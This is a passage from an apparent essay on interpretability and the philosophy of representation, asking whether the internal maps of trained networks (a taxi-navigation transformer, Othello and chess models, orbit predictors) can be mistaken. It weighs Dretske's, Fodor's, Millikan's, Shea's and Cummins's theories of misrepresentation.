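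The network tracks the taxi by reading the corner states from previous moves and updating them. When the researchers erased these past positions on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy with which they could read the current corner fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. At each move, the network adds activity, called the position signal here, along the current corner's direction. Some stray activity always occurs along other corners' directions too. The 4,516 directions occupy a small part of the available space, with 244 dimensions accounting for 90% of their variation, so stray activity raises the scores of many corners at once.

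In the earlier example with two activations, corner A has the direction (1, 0) and corner B has (0.6, 0.8). A position signal of 3 for A, plus stray activity of (0, 1), gives activations of (3, 1), so A scores 3 and B scores 2.6. If the signal drops to 1 and the stray activity stays the same, the activations become (1, 1), so A scores 1 and B scores 1.4. B is now the most active corner, although the only change was a weaker signal for A.

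How much stray activity this takes depends on how far the two directions overlap. Let c be their overlap, which is 0.6 here, w the position signal for A, and n the stray activity toward B at right angles to A. A's score is w and B's is cw + n√(1 − c²), so B overtakes A when

n > w√((1 − c)/(1 + c))

The stray activity has to exceed 46% of the signal when the overlap is 0.65, 67% when it is 0.38, and 92% when it is 0.08. A slightly weak signal therefore allows only corners that overlap strongly with B to become the most active, while a very weak signal allows almost any corner to do so. The real network has thousands of directions instead of two, but the measurements by Beckmann and colleagues follow this pattern. The table gives medians for three kinds of slip in which a wrong corner becomes the most active.

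| Kind of slip | Share of illegal turns | Position signal | Overlap with the true corner | Legal turns in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers, next turn still legal | none | 360 | 0.65 | all |
| Leads to an illegal turn | 25% | 244 | 0.38 | a third |
| Position almost lost | 29% | 171 | 0.08 | none |

In another 24% of illegal turns, the true corner is still the most active, but several wrong corners are active enough that together they make an illegal turn likely. A further 16% happen late in long rides, when a state that promotes stopping is active and the stray activity is unusually high. In most of the rest, an illegal turn was sampled even though such turns had a total probability below 0.1%.

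The researchers tested this explanation by causing the failure and by repairing it. To cause it, they added a wrong corner's direction to the activations in 400 rides that were going well. At the strongest setting, this made the network's top choice illegal in 48% of the rides, compared with 12% for a random direction. All of the illegal turns in that 48% would have been legal at the inserted corner. To repair failures, they removed the stray activity just before an illegal turn. This reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 80% when a moderately overlapping corner had become dominant, and by 63% when the position was almost lost.

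Unlike the Othello edits, these repairs started with the network's own mistakes, and correcting the position fixed most of them.

### Why corners with the same exits lie close together

Slips that the model recovers from are harmless because the wrong corner usually has the same legal turns as the right one. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the corners into 104 groups by their legal turns and found that 91% of the corner directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Corners that are near each other in Manhattan also have somewhat similar directions, but the effect is weaker.

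One likely cause is the order in which the network learns. Learning which exits are open reduces the loss before the network can distinguish one corner from another. The researchers followed a smaller network through training. After 1,500 updates, it had the exact set of legal turns for 87% of corners, but the researchers could reliably identify only 9% of corners from its activations. After 10,000 updates, the figures were 99% and 71%. The network seems to group corners by their exits first and distinguish the corners within each group later.

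The groups largely persist after that, and the researchers suggest this is because grouping protects the network from errors. If the network confuses two corners in the same group, it can use earlier moves to recover its position before the error spreads. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers infer it from how the directions are arranged. A stronger test would compare this network with one that had learned equally good corner directions without the grouping.

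The grouping could also suggest that a corner's state represents only its exits. The position edits are evidence against this, because they tested whether the network picked the one move that leads to the destination. If north and east are both open, the exits alone don't determine which one leads there, so a state that carried only the exits could not have produced the right turn so reliably.

### Detours, compression and a stronger signal

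The same explanation covers most of the other failures from 2024. The harder version of the detour test replaced the network's own choice with the least likely legal turn on about three quarters of moves, as long as the destination stayed within reach. The network made an illegal turn in 25.6% of these rides. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced turn weakened the position signal no more than a turn the network had chosen. Repeated forced turns weakened it more, because they left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, after an unlikely series of turns.

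Their result on compression is more surprising. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activations identified the correct corner at the end of both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The low score had suggested that the network fails to recognize when two routes have reached the same corner. Instead, the network lost track of its position later, during the long continuations, in the usual way. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

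A high score can also be misleading. Early in training, the smaller network scored 0.40 on compression even though fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets. It got that score because it allowed the same wrong continuations after both routes.

Finally, the researchers strengthened the position signal by adding the direction for the taxi's true corner to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A network with no usable map could not have benefited in this way. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal may not be the only problem. The method helps diagnose the failures but is not a practical remedy, because it requires someone to know where the taxi is.

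### The shortest-route networks

None of this shows that the other two networks in the 2024 study had accurate representations. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same tests to them and found very little of a map.

| Measure | Shortest | Noisy shortest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Corners where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
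| Next corner found by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Corners with exactly the right legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Rides with no illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The first row may make the shortest-route network look worse than it is. It uses directions found by averaging, which identified the current corner only 53.9% of the time. A trained probe on the same network identified it 92.3% of the time, close to the 2024 result. Yet position edits along the probe's directions worked 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the averaged directions. The network's activations therefore contain the taxi's position, but the directions that identify it more accurately control the next turn less reliably. Both networks also have a working goal compass, which is probably most of what they need for a direct route.

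The training data seems to explain the difference. Random routes cover the whole street network, whereas shortest routes include only the efficient ways across it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random legal games scored well on compression and distinction, and one trained on championship games scored badly.

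### Internal states that change as the world does

So far a faithful map has meant one that passes a series of tests. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a general definition. Let s be the state of the world, a an action, and f(s, a) the state of the world that results. (In the formula for world models given earlier, f stood for part of the network.) Let r(s) be the internal state that goes with s, and let f̂ be the network's own rule for predicting its next internal state. The condition is

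f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and every action. They call it an equivariance condition, because it requires a change in the world and a change inside the network to correspond. Suppose the taxi is at A, the move is north, and the corner one block north is C. For the right side, we drive to C and see what internal state the network has there. For the left side, we start with the internal state for A and let the network update it for a move north. Both have to give the internal state for C.

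A network could stretch, rotate or scramble its coordinates in any way and still meet the condition, as long as its rule for updating them changed to match. But a network that gave every corner the same internal state would satisfy the equation, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also require different states of the world to have different internal states.

Even merging only some corners causes problems. If A and B share an internal state, the left side of the equation is the same for both, so the corners north of A and B must also share an internal state, as must every pair of corners reached from A and B by the same moves. A network that merged all corners with the same exits would soon violate the condition, because the same moves from two such corners often lead to corners with different exits.

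To measure how faithful a network is, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider give it a starting observation and a list of actions, then have it predict a series of internal states without further observations. They compare these predictions with the internal states the network forms when it sees what actually happened. They tested three types of network (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. None of them was faithful. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. When the networks learned from images, their predictions for the cart and pole drifted from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

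Their experiments with artificial faults show why no single measure is enough. They used the true simulator as the model and damaged one part at a time. When they added noise to the predictions, the reward fell but the current state could still be decoded perfectly. Adding noise to the step that turns observations into internal states could leave both decoding accuracy and reward high while making predictions over 30 steps very inaccurate. In the trained networks, velocities were harder to decode than positions, especially from images, so part of the fault probably lies in what the networks extract from their observations.

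### Training for a better map

The equivariance condition can also serve as a training goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a small second network that predicts the next internal state from the current one and the next symbol. Its errors add to the loss, which pushes the main network toward states that change predictably. The small network isn't needed after training.

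The paper proves that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, each internal state contains everything in the past symbols that is useful for predicting future ones. The internal state determines the probabilities of the next symbol, the state and that symbol together determine the next internal state, and these steps can be repeated to the end of the sequence. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because this type of network can look back at earlier symbols and so doesn't need to keep a complete summary of them. The theorem covers only information that helps predict symbols, so it would not require the network to distinguish two corners if being at one rather than the other could never affect the rest of any ride.

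On random taxi routes, the new objective modestly improved on ordinary training of the same network. The share of valid rides rose from 97.0% to 98.7%. With random detours on three quarters of the moves, it rose from 85% to 95%, and the compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues tested the released versions of both networks and got lower compression scores, 0.52 and 0.56, with a smaller gap. They found clearer differences in the networks' internal representations. Probes for the next corner were right 94.8% of the time with the new objective and 81.9% without it, and a wrong corner became the most active on 0.24% of moves, compared with 0.56%.

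Both of these networks are much smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter network from 2024, but they navigate better. Yet position edits worked at more corners in the large network, and corners could be identified from its activations about as well as from theirs. The small networks slip less often, so they seem to navigate better because they keep better track of the taxi. Their size may not be the reason, since they went through the training data six times and the large network only once.

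### Orbits without Newton's law

Another way to investigate what a network has learned is to train it on new tasks and examine its answers, without reading its activations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, called an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way instead of another. The researchers train copies of a network on many small, artificial datasets in which the answers depend only on the true state of the world. If the network has organized its inputs by that state, each copy should give the same answer to any two inputs that share a state, and the copies should often give different answers to inputs whose states differ.

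Their main example was planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's state consists of its bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then trained copies of the network further on simple functions of this state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

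They then trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives it as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. To find the law it was implicitly following, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simple method the true state instead, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so there was enough data to find it.

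A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network could predict such orbits almost perfectly without representing that mass. One might therefore object that it is unfair to expect the network's predictions of force to reflect the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection with another experiment, in which each system contained two bodies of similar mass, so that both masses affected the motion. They also supplied two values of the force from every system they tested. The search then returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is still very different from Newton's law.

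The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't organize its predictions around Newtonian mechanics, but it doesn't show that the network misrepresented anything while predicting orbits. Kepler described the shapes of the orbits accurately before anyone had a theory of force, and a network might do the same. It might also contain some of the Newtonian quantities in a form that the further training didn't use. The strange formulas describe the network after the researchers had trained it to output forces, and those outputs are false as statements about force.

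The same paper reports an Othello result that resembles the grouping of corners. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. More generally, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if they permitted the same moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks may rely on a less detailed version of the state. The taxi network makes this harder to infer from behavior alone, because it groups corners by their legal moves but can still tell nearly all of them apart.

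### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, deliberately looked for failures. They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, using six sets of games and four training methods. On ordinary games, the networks trained on the most data made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time. They then had each network play Black against an adversary that always picks the legal move after which some illegal reply is most probable.

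This adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network with ordinary training on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 38% of games, but in 86% when each game started with 60 random moves, which led to positions unlike those in the training data. None of the 24 networks was sound, in the sense of always producing legal moves.

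They also asked whether the networks' errors came from an incorrect internal board. They used probes to read the board from the last layer, and had another adversary choose the moves that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this adversary caused illegal moves less often than random play did. When it did cause one, the move was legal on the board the probe had read in only 14% of cases. (The paper describes this measure in two opposite ways, and only this reading fits its conclusion.) The board read from the activations was therefore usually accurate enough to rule out the move, but the network made it anyway.

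Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the networks the decoded board plays no causal role in choosing moves. They add that the changes to the last layer that would most improve the probe's board are almost at right angles to those that would most improve the predicted move. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. Measurements at the last layer could also miss a network that uses the board in an earlier layer to choose its move. In the taxi network, for example, position edits worked best at layer 11 of 48. Because the chess study relies on attacks and on measurements at the last layer, it doesn't show whether an earlier state was guiding the moves, or whether that state was false.

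Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable once games went past 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks have no abstract representation of the board. The explanation may be simpler, because networks of this design learn separate parameters for each place in a sequence, and those for places past the 150th had received no training. The taxi network does have a map, yet it has the same limit at around 100 moves.

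### Where the error lies

Beckmann and colleagues describe the taxi network's failures as misrecruitment, in which the network has the right representations but applies the wrong one. On the account of content and target given earlier, many of these failures are also misrepresentations. If the taxi is at A but the direction for B is the most active, the network represents the taxi as being at B, even if its map of how corners connect is perfect. A driver with a flawless street map can make the same mistake by pointing to the wrong junction. In Cummins's terms, the network's error is unforced because the network has a state for A.

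The clearest false states occur in the quarter of illegal turns in which a moderately overlapping corner wins. The turns in which the position is almost lost are less clear, because the true signal is so weak, and so many other corners are slightly active, that the network may not represent the taxi as being anywhere in particular. The control networks have a different kind of false state. When DreamerV3 predicts a pole's motion and the decoded angles differ from the real ones, its internal states misrepresent where the pole will be.

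When the taxi makes an illegal turn even though the true corner is still the most active, the network seems to be using a correct representation badly, because the combined activity of weaker corners outweighs the true one in the later layers. This reading assumes that the network represents only the most active corner. If the whole pattern of activity carries the content, the pattern is partly false in these cases too. This problem doesn't arise for the rides without a goal compass, where the taxi keeps to real streets but never arrives. The fault there is in how the network chooses among legal turns.

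We can't tell which kind of failure occurred from the map rebuilt from outputs, the compression scores or the formulas for gravity, because each would look much the same whether a network had a false state, no state, or a correct state that it didn't use. The chess results are more informative, since the decoded boards are usually right about the illegal move, but they show that the network misused a correct representation only if the board plays a part in choosing moves. Researchers looked inside the shortest-route taxi networks and found few reliable corner states, which suggests a missing map more than a false one, although a map in a format that these tests don't detect would give the same low scores.

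## What makes an internal state mistaken about one thing rather than correct about another?

We have been calling the network's B state wrong when it is the most active state but the taxi is at corner A. This assumes that the state represents B rather than "B or A". If it represented "B or A", it would be correct at both corners. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of ruling out such alternatives the disjunction problem, since a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". Philosophers have proposed several ways to rule them out, and each makes error depend on something different.

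### Horses, and cows at night

In a standard example, someone sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. An image network could make the same mistake. One of its states might become active for 95 of 100 pictures of horses, 10 of 100 pictures of cows at night, and none of 800 pictures of other things. The natural description is that the state represents horses, is wrong about 10 cows, and misses 5 horses.

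A purely correlational theory has trouble supporting this description. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes Fred Dretske's early, strict account of information, on which a state carries the information that something is the case only if the state makes it certain, given some background conditions. Of the 105 activations, 95 are for horses, so an active state makes "horse" only about 90% likely, but it makes "horse or cow at night" certain. If the state's content is the information it carries, none of the 105 activations is an error.

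We could instead look for the content that best matches the state's activity overall. Suppose the 10 cows that activate the state are the only ones whose outline in the dark resembles a horse's.

| Proposed content | Active when the content is false | Inactive when the content is true |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10 | 5 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0 | 95 |
| Horse or horse-like cow at night | 0 | 5 |
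| Anything that activates the state | 0 | 0 |

"Horse" matches the state better than "horse or cow at night", because the state does not respond to 90 of the cows. But a narrower disjunction matches better still, and the best match is a content under which the state can never be mistaken.

Correlation also changes with how often each animal appears in the network's inputs. If there were 1,000 cows at night and the same share of them activated the state, 100 of the 195 activations would be for cows. The state would then occur slightly more often with cows than with horses, even though the network had not changed.

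### Dretske and the function of indicating

Dretske later added the idea of function. A doorbell's ring means that someone has pushed the button, even when a fault makes it ring by itself, because the doorbell's function is to signal that someone is there. People give the doorbell this function, but as Feser (2010) recounts, Dretske thought that other functions come from nature, for example from the needs of marine bacteria that rely on a simple sense organ.

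Learning can also give an internal state the function of indicating something. In Stich's summary, an animal has an internal state C that indicates some condition F, and a trainer rewards the animal for making a certain movement when F is present. C comes to cause the movement because C indicates F. From then on, C has the function of indicating F, and it misrepresents when it occurs without F.

Suppose our network learned to name animals from daytime pictures alone, and the state was active only for horses in those pictures. Training connected the state to the output "horse" because the state indicated horses. When a cow at night later activates it, the state fails to perform the function it acquired in training, which is to indicate horses.

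The difficulty is determining what the state indicated during training. If the training set had included a cow at night, the state would have been active for that too. So perhaps it indicated "horse or horse-like cow at night" all along, and the training set happened to contain no such cows. We could count only the pictures used in training, but then a network trained on brown horses would be making a mistake when the state responded to a white one. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't show how misrepresentation is possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although he thinks some aspects of the failure point toward a better theory.

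The learning period in Dretske's theory is easier to identify in a trained network than in an animal, whose learning has no clear end. A network's parameters usually stop changing on a known date, and its developers may have a complete record of the training data. But the theory's requirement of certainty is harder to meet, because training rarely produces a state that makes anything certain. We would have to accept states that merely raise a probability. In our example, activity raises the probability of a horse from 10% to about 90%. It also raises the probability of a horse-like cow at night from 1% to about 9.5%, which is a slightly larger proportional increase. Under the weaker standard, the state could therefore again count as representing "horse or horse-like cow at night".

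### Fodor and asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to history. His theory is close to the correlational ones, and *Covariance II* treats it as one of them, but Fodor adds a condition about how a state's causes are related. Horses cause the horse state, and so do some cows at night. The cows cause it only because horses do, since a cow that looked like a horse would have no effect on a state that didn't respond to horses. But horses would still cause the state if cows at night never did. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and on his theory the state represents horses because they are the cause that doesn't depend on the other.

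In principle, we could test this on a network. We would first alter it so that cows at night no longer activate the state, and check that horses still do. Then we would go back to the original network, remove its response to horses, and check that the response to cows disappears as well. If both checks pass, the response to cows depends on the response to horses but not the reverse, so the state represents horses.

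The result may depend on how we remove the response to horses. Suppose horses and cows both activate the state through an earlier one that detects a horse-like outline. If we disable the earlier state, both responses disappear, but each depends on the outline rather than on the other response. On Fodor's theory, the state may then represent horse-like outlines, in which case responding to a cow that has one is not a mistake. A different change might disable the detection of manes and hooves in daylight but leave the response to dark shapes intact. Then the response to cows at night wouldn't depend on the response to horses. The theory doesn't give a definite answer unless we can say which change is relevant.

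### Millikan and the users of a representation

Dretske's later theory belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that most of these theories define a thing's function as what natural selection, or a similar process, favored it for. Ruth Millikan's version focuses on how a system uses a representation rather than on what causes the representation.

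Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the distinction with monkeys' alarm calls, where the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. A call is true when the response to it would help the consumer survive. Running into a tree helps when there is a leopard, so the leopard call means that there is a leopard.

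This removes the problem about frequency. Even if nine out of ten calls were false alarms, the call would still mean "leopard", because leopards are what made running into trees worthwhile. In the image network, the consumers are the later layers that turn the horse state into the output "horse". If that output succeeds only when the picture shows a horse, the state represents a horse, no matter how many pictures of cows activate it.

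The best-known difficulty for teleosemantics, raised by Fodor, concerns frogs, which snap their tongues at small dark things that fly past. If every small dark flying thing near a frog is a fly, and every fly there is small and dark, then selection for catching flies and selection for catching small dark flying things look the same from a biological point of view. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports this complaint but still uses ideas from teleosemantics in its own account of AI systems.

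Cummins takes up the complaint in the argument that follows *More about Error*, and adds that the correlation between flies and dark specks could be a coincidence. A coincidence that lasts long enough affects selection just as a law does.

An adaptive representation need not be correct. A field mouse may do well by mistaking crows for hawks, and a trout by taking every small black particle for an insect. Conversely, a trout might correctly represent the position of an insect above the water, despite the way water bends light, but this would do it no good if its jumping routine already compensated for the bending. Similarly, correcting an error in one layer of a network could fail to help if later layers had already adjusted to it.

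The inedible particles are less of a problem for Millikan than Cummins suggests. Snapping at everything can be an adaptive policy for the trout even if some snaps fail. Because the trout gets nothing from the particles, only the insects explain why snapping was beneficial overall. We can therefore still treat snapping at a particle as a tolerable error.

Cummins's other objection is harder to answer. A rat's internal map of a maze helps the rat because the map matches the maze. If we then say the map is correct because it helps, we have reversed the explanation. Accuracy was supposed to explain success, and it can't do that if it consists in success.

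### Shea and stabilized success

Nicholas Shea also ties content to success, but he allows processes other than evolution to determine what counts as success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) lists the three processes he accepts: natural selection, an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. Each makes some kinds of behavior persist. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behavior that produced it.

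Frogs snap at little black flying things, but the behavior became stable because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious. Their size and color don't explain why catching them was good for frogs. So a frog that swallows a black pellet has failed, even though its tongue moved as usual.

Shea's reply rules out "small dark thing" but is less help in choosing between "fly" and "nutritious thing", since both properties are part of the explanation. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this indeterminacy as a leading reason for doubting that any naturalistic theory of content can succeed, and notes that philosophers have proposed many solutions without settling the matter. For a horse detector, the alternatives might be "horse" and "thing the network should call a horse", which usually apply to the same inputs, but not when a label is wrong.

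### Does gradient descent select anything?

Millikan's and Shea's theories apply to a trained network only if training can give its states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can, because training is a selective process. One objection is that natural selection acts on a population of organisms, while ordinary training adjusts a single network. This difference matters less on Shea's theory, where learning from feedback can give an animal's states functions even if it doesn't compete with other animals.

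The procedure described earlier, usually gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. This gives us a reason to treat the horses and the cows differently. Suppose that activating the horse state lowers the loss by 0.5 on each of the 95 horse pictures and raises it by 0.5 on each of the 10 cow pictures. The net reduction is 42.5 (47.5 − 5). Training preserves the state because it lowers the loss on horses, even though it raises the loss on cows. The state's correlation with the two kinds of animal doesn't capture this difference.

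The same reasoning excludes side effects. Philosophers often use the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, if a network's state happens to correlate with a property of the picture that makes no difference to the loss, training does not give the state the function of indicating that property, even if a probe can read the property from it.

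It can be hard to tell why training favored a particular state, since the loss applies to the network's output, not to individual states. When the taxi network confuses two corners with the same exits, the immediate increase in loss is small, so training has put little pressure on the network to avoid such errors. They would still be malfunctions if training preserved each corner's state because it marked that corner. But in these cases the history of training gives the least evidence about whether the state should distinguish the two corners.

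Different stages of training may also give a model different functions. Williams argues that a language model trained only to predict the next word acquires the function of producing probable words, whether or not they are true. Further training on people's ratings of its answers can select against false answers because they are false. Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) likewise argues that models trained on human feedback can have the kind of causal history that gives their internal states meaning of their own. Whether a model without such feedback represents anything beyond text is a separate question.

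### When the labels are wrong

Now suppose the people who labeled the pictures were fooled too, and labeled all 10 horse-like cows "horse". Activating the state for these cows now lowers the loss. If each activation lowers the loss by 0.5, the total reduction is 52.5 instead of 42.5, and the cows are part of the reason training preserved the state.

The loss on each picture depends only on the probability the network gives to the label, so once the picture and label are fixed, training is the same whether a horse or a cow stood in front of the camera. The frog's case is different because a fly feeds the frog whatever anyone calls it.

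The strictest conclusion is that the state's function is to indicate which pictures are labeled "horse". On this view, the state is correct when it responds to a cow at night, and the network has learned exactly what it was trained to learn. We could still say that the network is wrong about the animal, but we would be applying our own standard.

A defender of Shea might reply that people labeled most of the pictures "horse" because they showed horses, so horses help explain why the network behaves as it does. Williams reasons similarly about human ratings, because he thinks the truth of an answer can influence training through the people who judge it. If 95 labels are right and 10 are wrong, we can reasonably say that the labels track horses imperfectly and that the network inherited their mistakes. But this reasoning gets weaker as the mistakes become more systematic. If the labelers call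 every horse-like cow at night a horse, "horse or horse-like cow at night" explains the labels better than "horse" does. We can then insist on "horse" only by appealing to what the labelers were trying to do.

Millikan's theory leaves a similar choice, because the standard of success depends on what we count as the state's consumer. If the consumer is only the later layers, as shaped by training, success means matching the label. If the consumer is a farmer who uses the network to count horses, success requires that the animals counted be horses. The second standard is more useful, but it may give the same state different contents for different users.

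On Dretske's theory, responding to the cows is not an error, because they are now among the things the state indicated while it was acquiring its role. On Fodor's theory, the answer depends on how the network learned the labels. If it learned to recognize horses and extended this to cows that look like them, its response to cows may still depend on its response to horses. If the wrong labels taught it a separate way of recognizing dark cows, it could lose either response and keep the other, and the state would have a disjunctive content.

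### Structural accounts

The theories so far start with the question of what a single state stands for, whereas a structural account starts with a set of states and the relations among them. On this account, the states form a representation at least partly because of a structural correspondence, which is a mapping under which relations among the states preserve relations among things in a domain.

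The standard biological example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains place cells that are each most active in a particular location. Williams describes how cells for adjacent places tend to have strong connections that make them active together. The pattern of connections therefore matches the pattern of distances between places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain can use these connections to find a short route to a goal before the rat moves.

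Cummins holds that such correspondences, not uses, determine content, which makes content completely separate from target. A map of one maze remains an accurate map of that maze even if a rat uses it in another, where it will lead the rat into walls. The theory works well for the taxi network's street map and the Othello board. It works less well for the horse state, because "horse" and "horse or horse-like cow at night" could occupy the same place among the network's other categories, close to "donkey" and far from "teapot".

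Structural correspondences are also easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman raised the problem in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had suggested that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose a network has a set of states V, with some relation S among them, and take any other collection D with the same number of members. Pair each state x with a different member g(x) of D. Then define a relation R on D by the rule

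R(g(x), g(y)) holds exactly when S(x, y) holds

The relations among the states match those among the members of D because we defined R to make them match. For the taxi network's corner directions, D could be any 4,516 grains of sand. So we learn nothing from the fact that some relation in the world matches the network's structure, except that the world contains enough things.

The usual response is to exclude relations as artificial as R and allow only ordinary ones, such as distance. This makes chance matches rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Williams imagines that the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Distance is an ordinary relation, but nobody would conclude from this match that the frog represents asteroids.

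### Why the system has to use the correspondence

The asteroids have no connection with what the frog does. Williams, following Shea, says that a correspondence can ground content only if a system exploits it. Exploiting a correspondence involves two conditions.

First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in color match some relation in the environment. No process in the brain responds to these differences, so the colors represent nothing.

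Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as some evidence that language models respond to relations between their internal states and not just to separate states. The experiment examined how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the models added a particular list of numbers to the activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list in other contexts, the output changed from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but when it worked, one fixed difference between activations played the same role for many countries.

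The second condition is that the system's success depends on how well its states match the domain. Chen and colleagues shifted two language models' activations toward or away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best. Williams points out that the researchers tested only the match with real geography. A match with something else, such as patterns in how people write about cities, might explain the models' success equally well or better. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to vary each match separately and compare the effects.

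The taxi network meets the first condition, because inserting a corner and a move usually activated the correct next corner. The second is harder to establish, because the networks that had poorer street maps and made more illegal turns were also trained on different data, so the map may not be the only cause. A direct test would be to distort the relations between corners in the random-route network while leaving its signal for the current corner intact.

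Requiring that a system exploit a correspondence solves Newman's problem by making representation depend on the system's tasks again. A correspondence can contribute to success only if something counts as success, and for Shea this depends on what stabilized the system's behavior. This kind of structural account therefore depends on history no less than Shea's account of the frog does. Cummins argues against requiring a selection history. He claims that if the match between map and maze explains why the rat finds its way, such a history adds nothing to the explanation, and that insisting on one makes representation irrelevant.

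### A network without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of a person. This Swampman behaves just as the person would, but has never learned anything and has no ancestors. If content depends on history, none of Swampman's thoughts are about anything. Landau and Keren use the case to ask whether AI systems need the right origin to have content.

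The thought experiment is easy to state exactly for a network. Suppose a random-number generator sets a network's 1.5 billion parameters and happens to produce the same values that training gave the taxi network. The two networks will compute identical activations on every ride, so probes and edits will give identical results. In both, the B state will sometimes overtake the A state and produce an illegal turn.

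On Millikan's theory, the B state of the chance network has no function, so it represents nothing and can't be mistaken. Dretske's theory has the same result until the network learns something. Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman has no settled content but thinks it can acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. It isn't clear how this would help the chance network, because its parameters don't change during use. People might keep it because it gives good directions and delete other networks that don't, which would resemble the second of Shea's processes. A copy of the trained network avoids this difficulty because its parameter values come from the original's training.

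Fodor's theory treats the two networks alike because they have the same causal dependencies. On Cummins's theory, they have the same content because their states have the same structure, but whether they have the same targets depends on how a part of a network gets its function. The chance network has targets too if a part's function is the role it plays now, but if that function depends on the part's history, the chance network has a map and doesn't use it to represent anything.

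The chance network shows that much of the explanation works without history. We can predict its next illegal turn from the strength of the position signal and the overlap between the corners, and prevent the turn by strengthening that signal. But we have no reason to call the turn a failure, because nobody built the network to navigate and no training rewarded it for doing so. A defender of history can accept that the causal explanation is useful and still say that content requires more. That position seems consistent, but it means that two researchers could be right to describe identical networks differently if the networks had different histories.

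A probe can read many properties from an untrained network, but few people would say that the network represents them all. This also favors theories based on training history, which explain why it doesn't. The chance network is a hard case only because it has the history of an untrained network and the behavior of a trained one.

The table below compares the theories. The middle column is about a cow that looks like a horse at night and that the labelers called a horse. The last column is about a network that arose by chance and hasn't learned anything yet.

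| Theory | What the standard of error depends on | Responding to the mislabeled cow | Chance network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state indicated when learning gave it its role | Correct | No content yet |
| Fodor | Which of the state's causes depends on the other | An error only if the response to cows depends on the response to horses | Same content as a trained copy |
| Millikan | What must be so for the state's consumers to succeed in the way that explains their existence | Correct if success means matching the label, an error if the consumer needs horses | No content |
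| Shea | The outcomes that stabilized the system's behavior | Depends on whether labels or horses best explain the training | No content yet |
| Cummins | Whether the content, fixed by structure, fits the target | An error if the content is a horse and the target is the animal | Same content, but perhaps no target |

### What this means for interpretability

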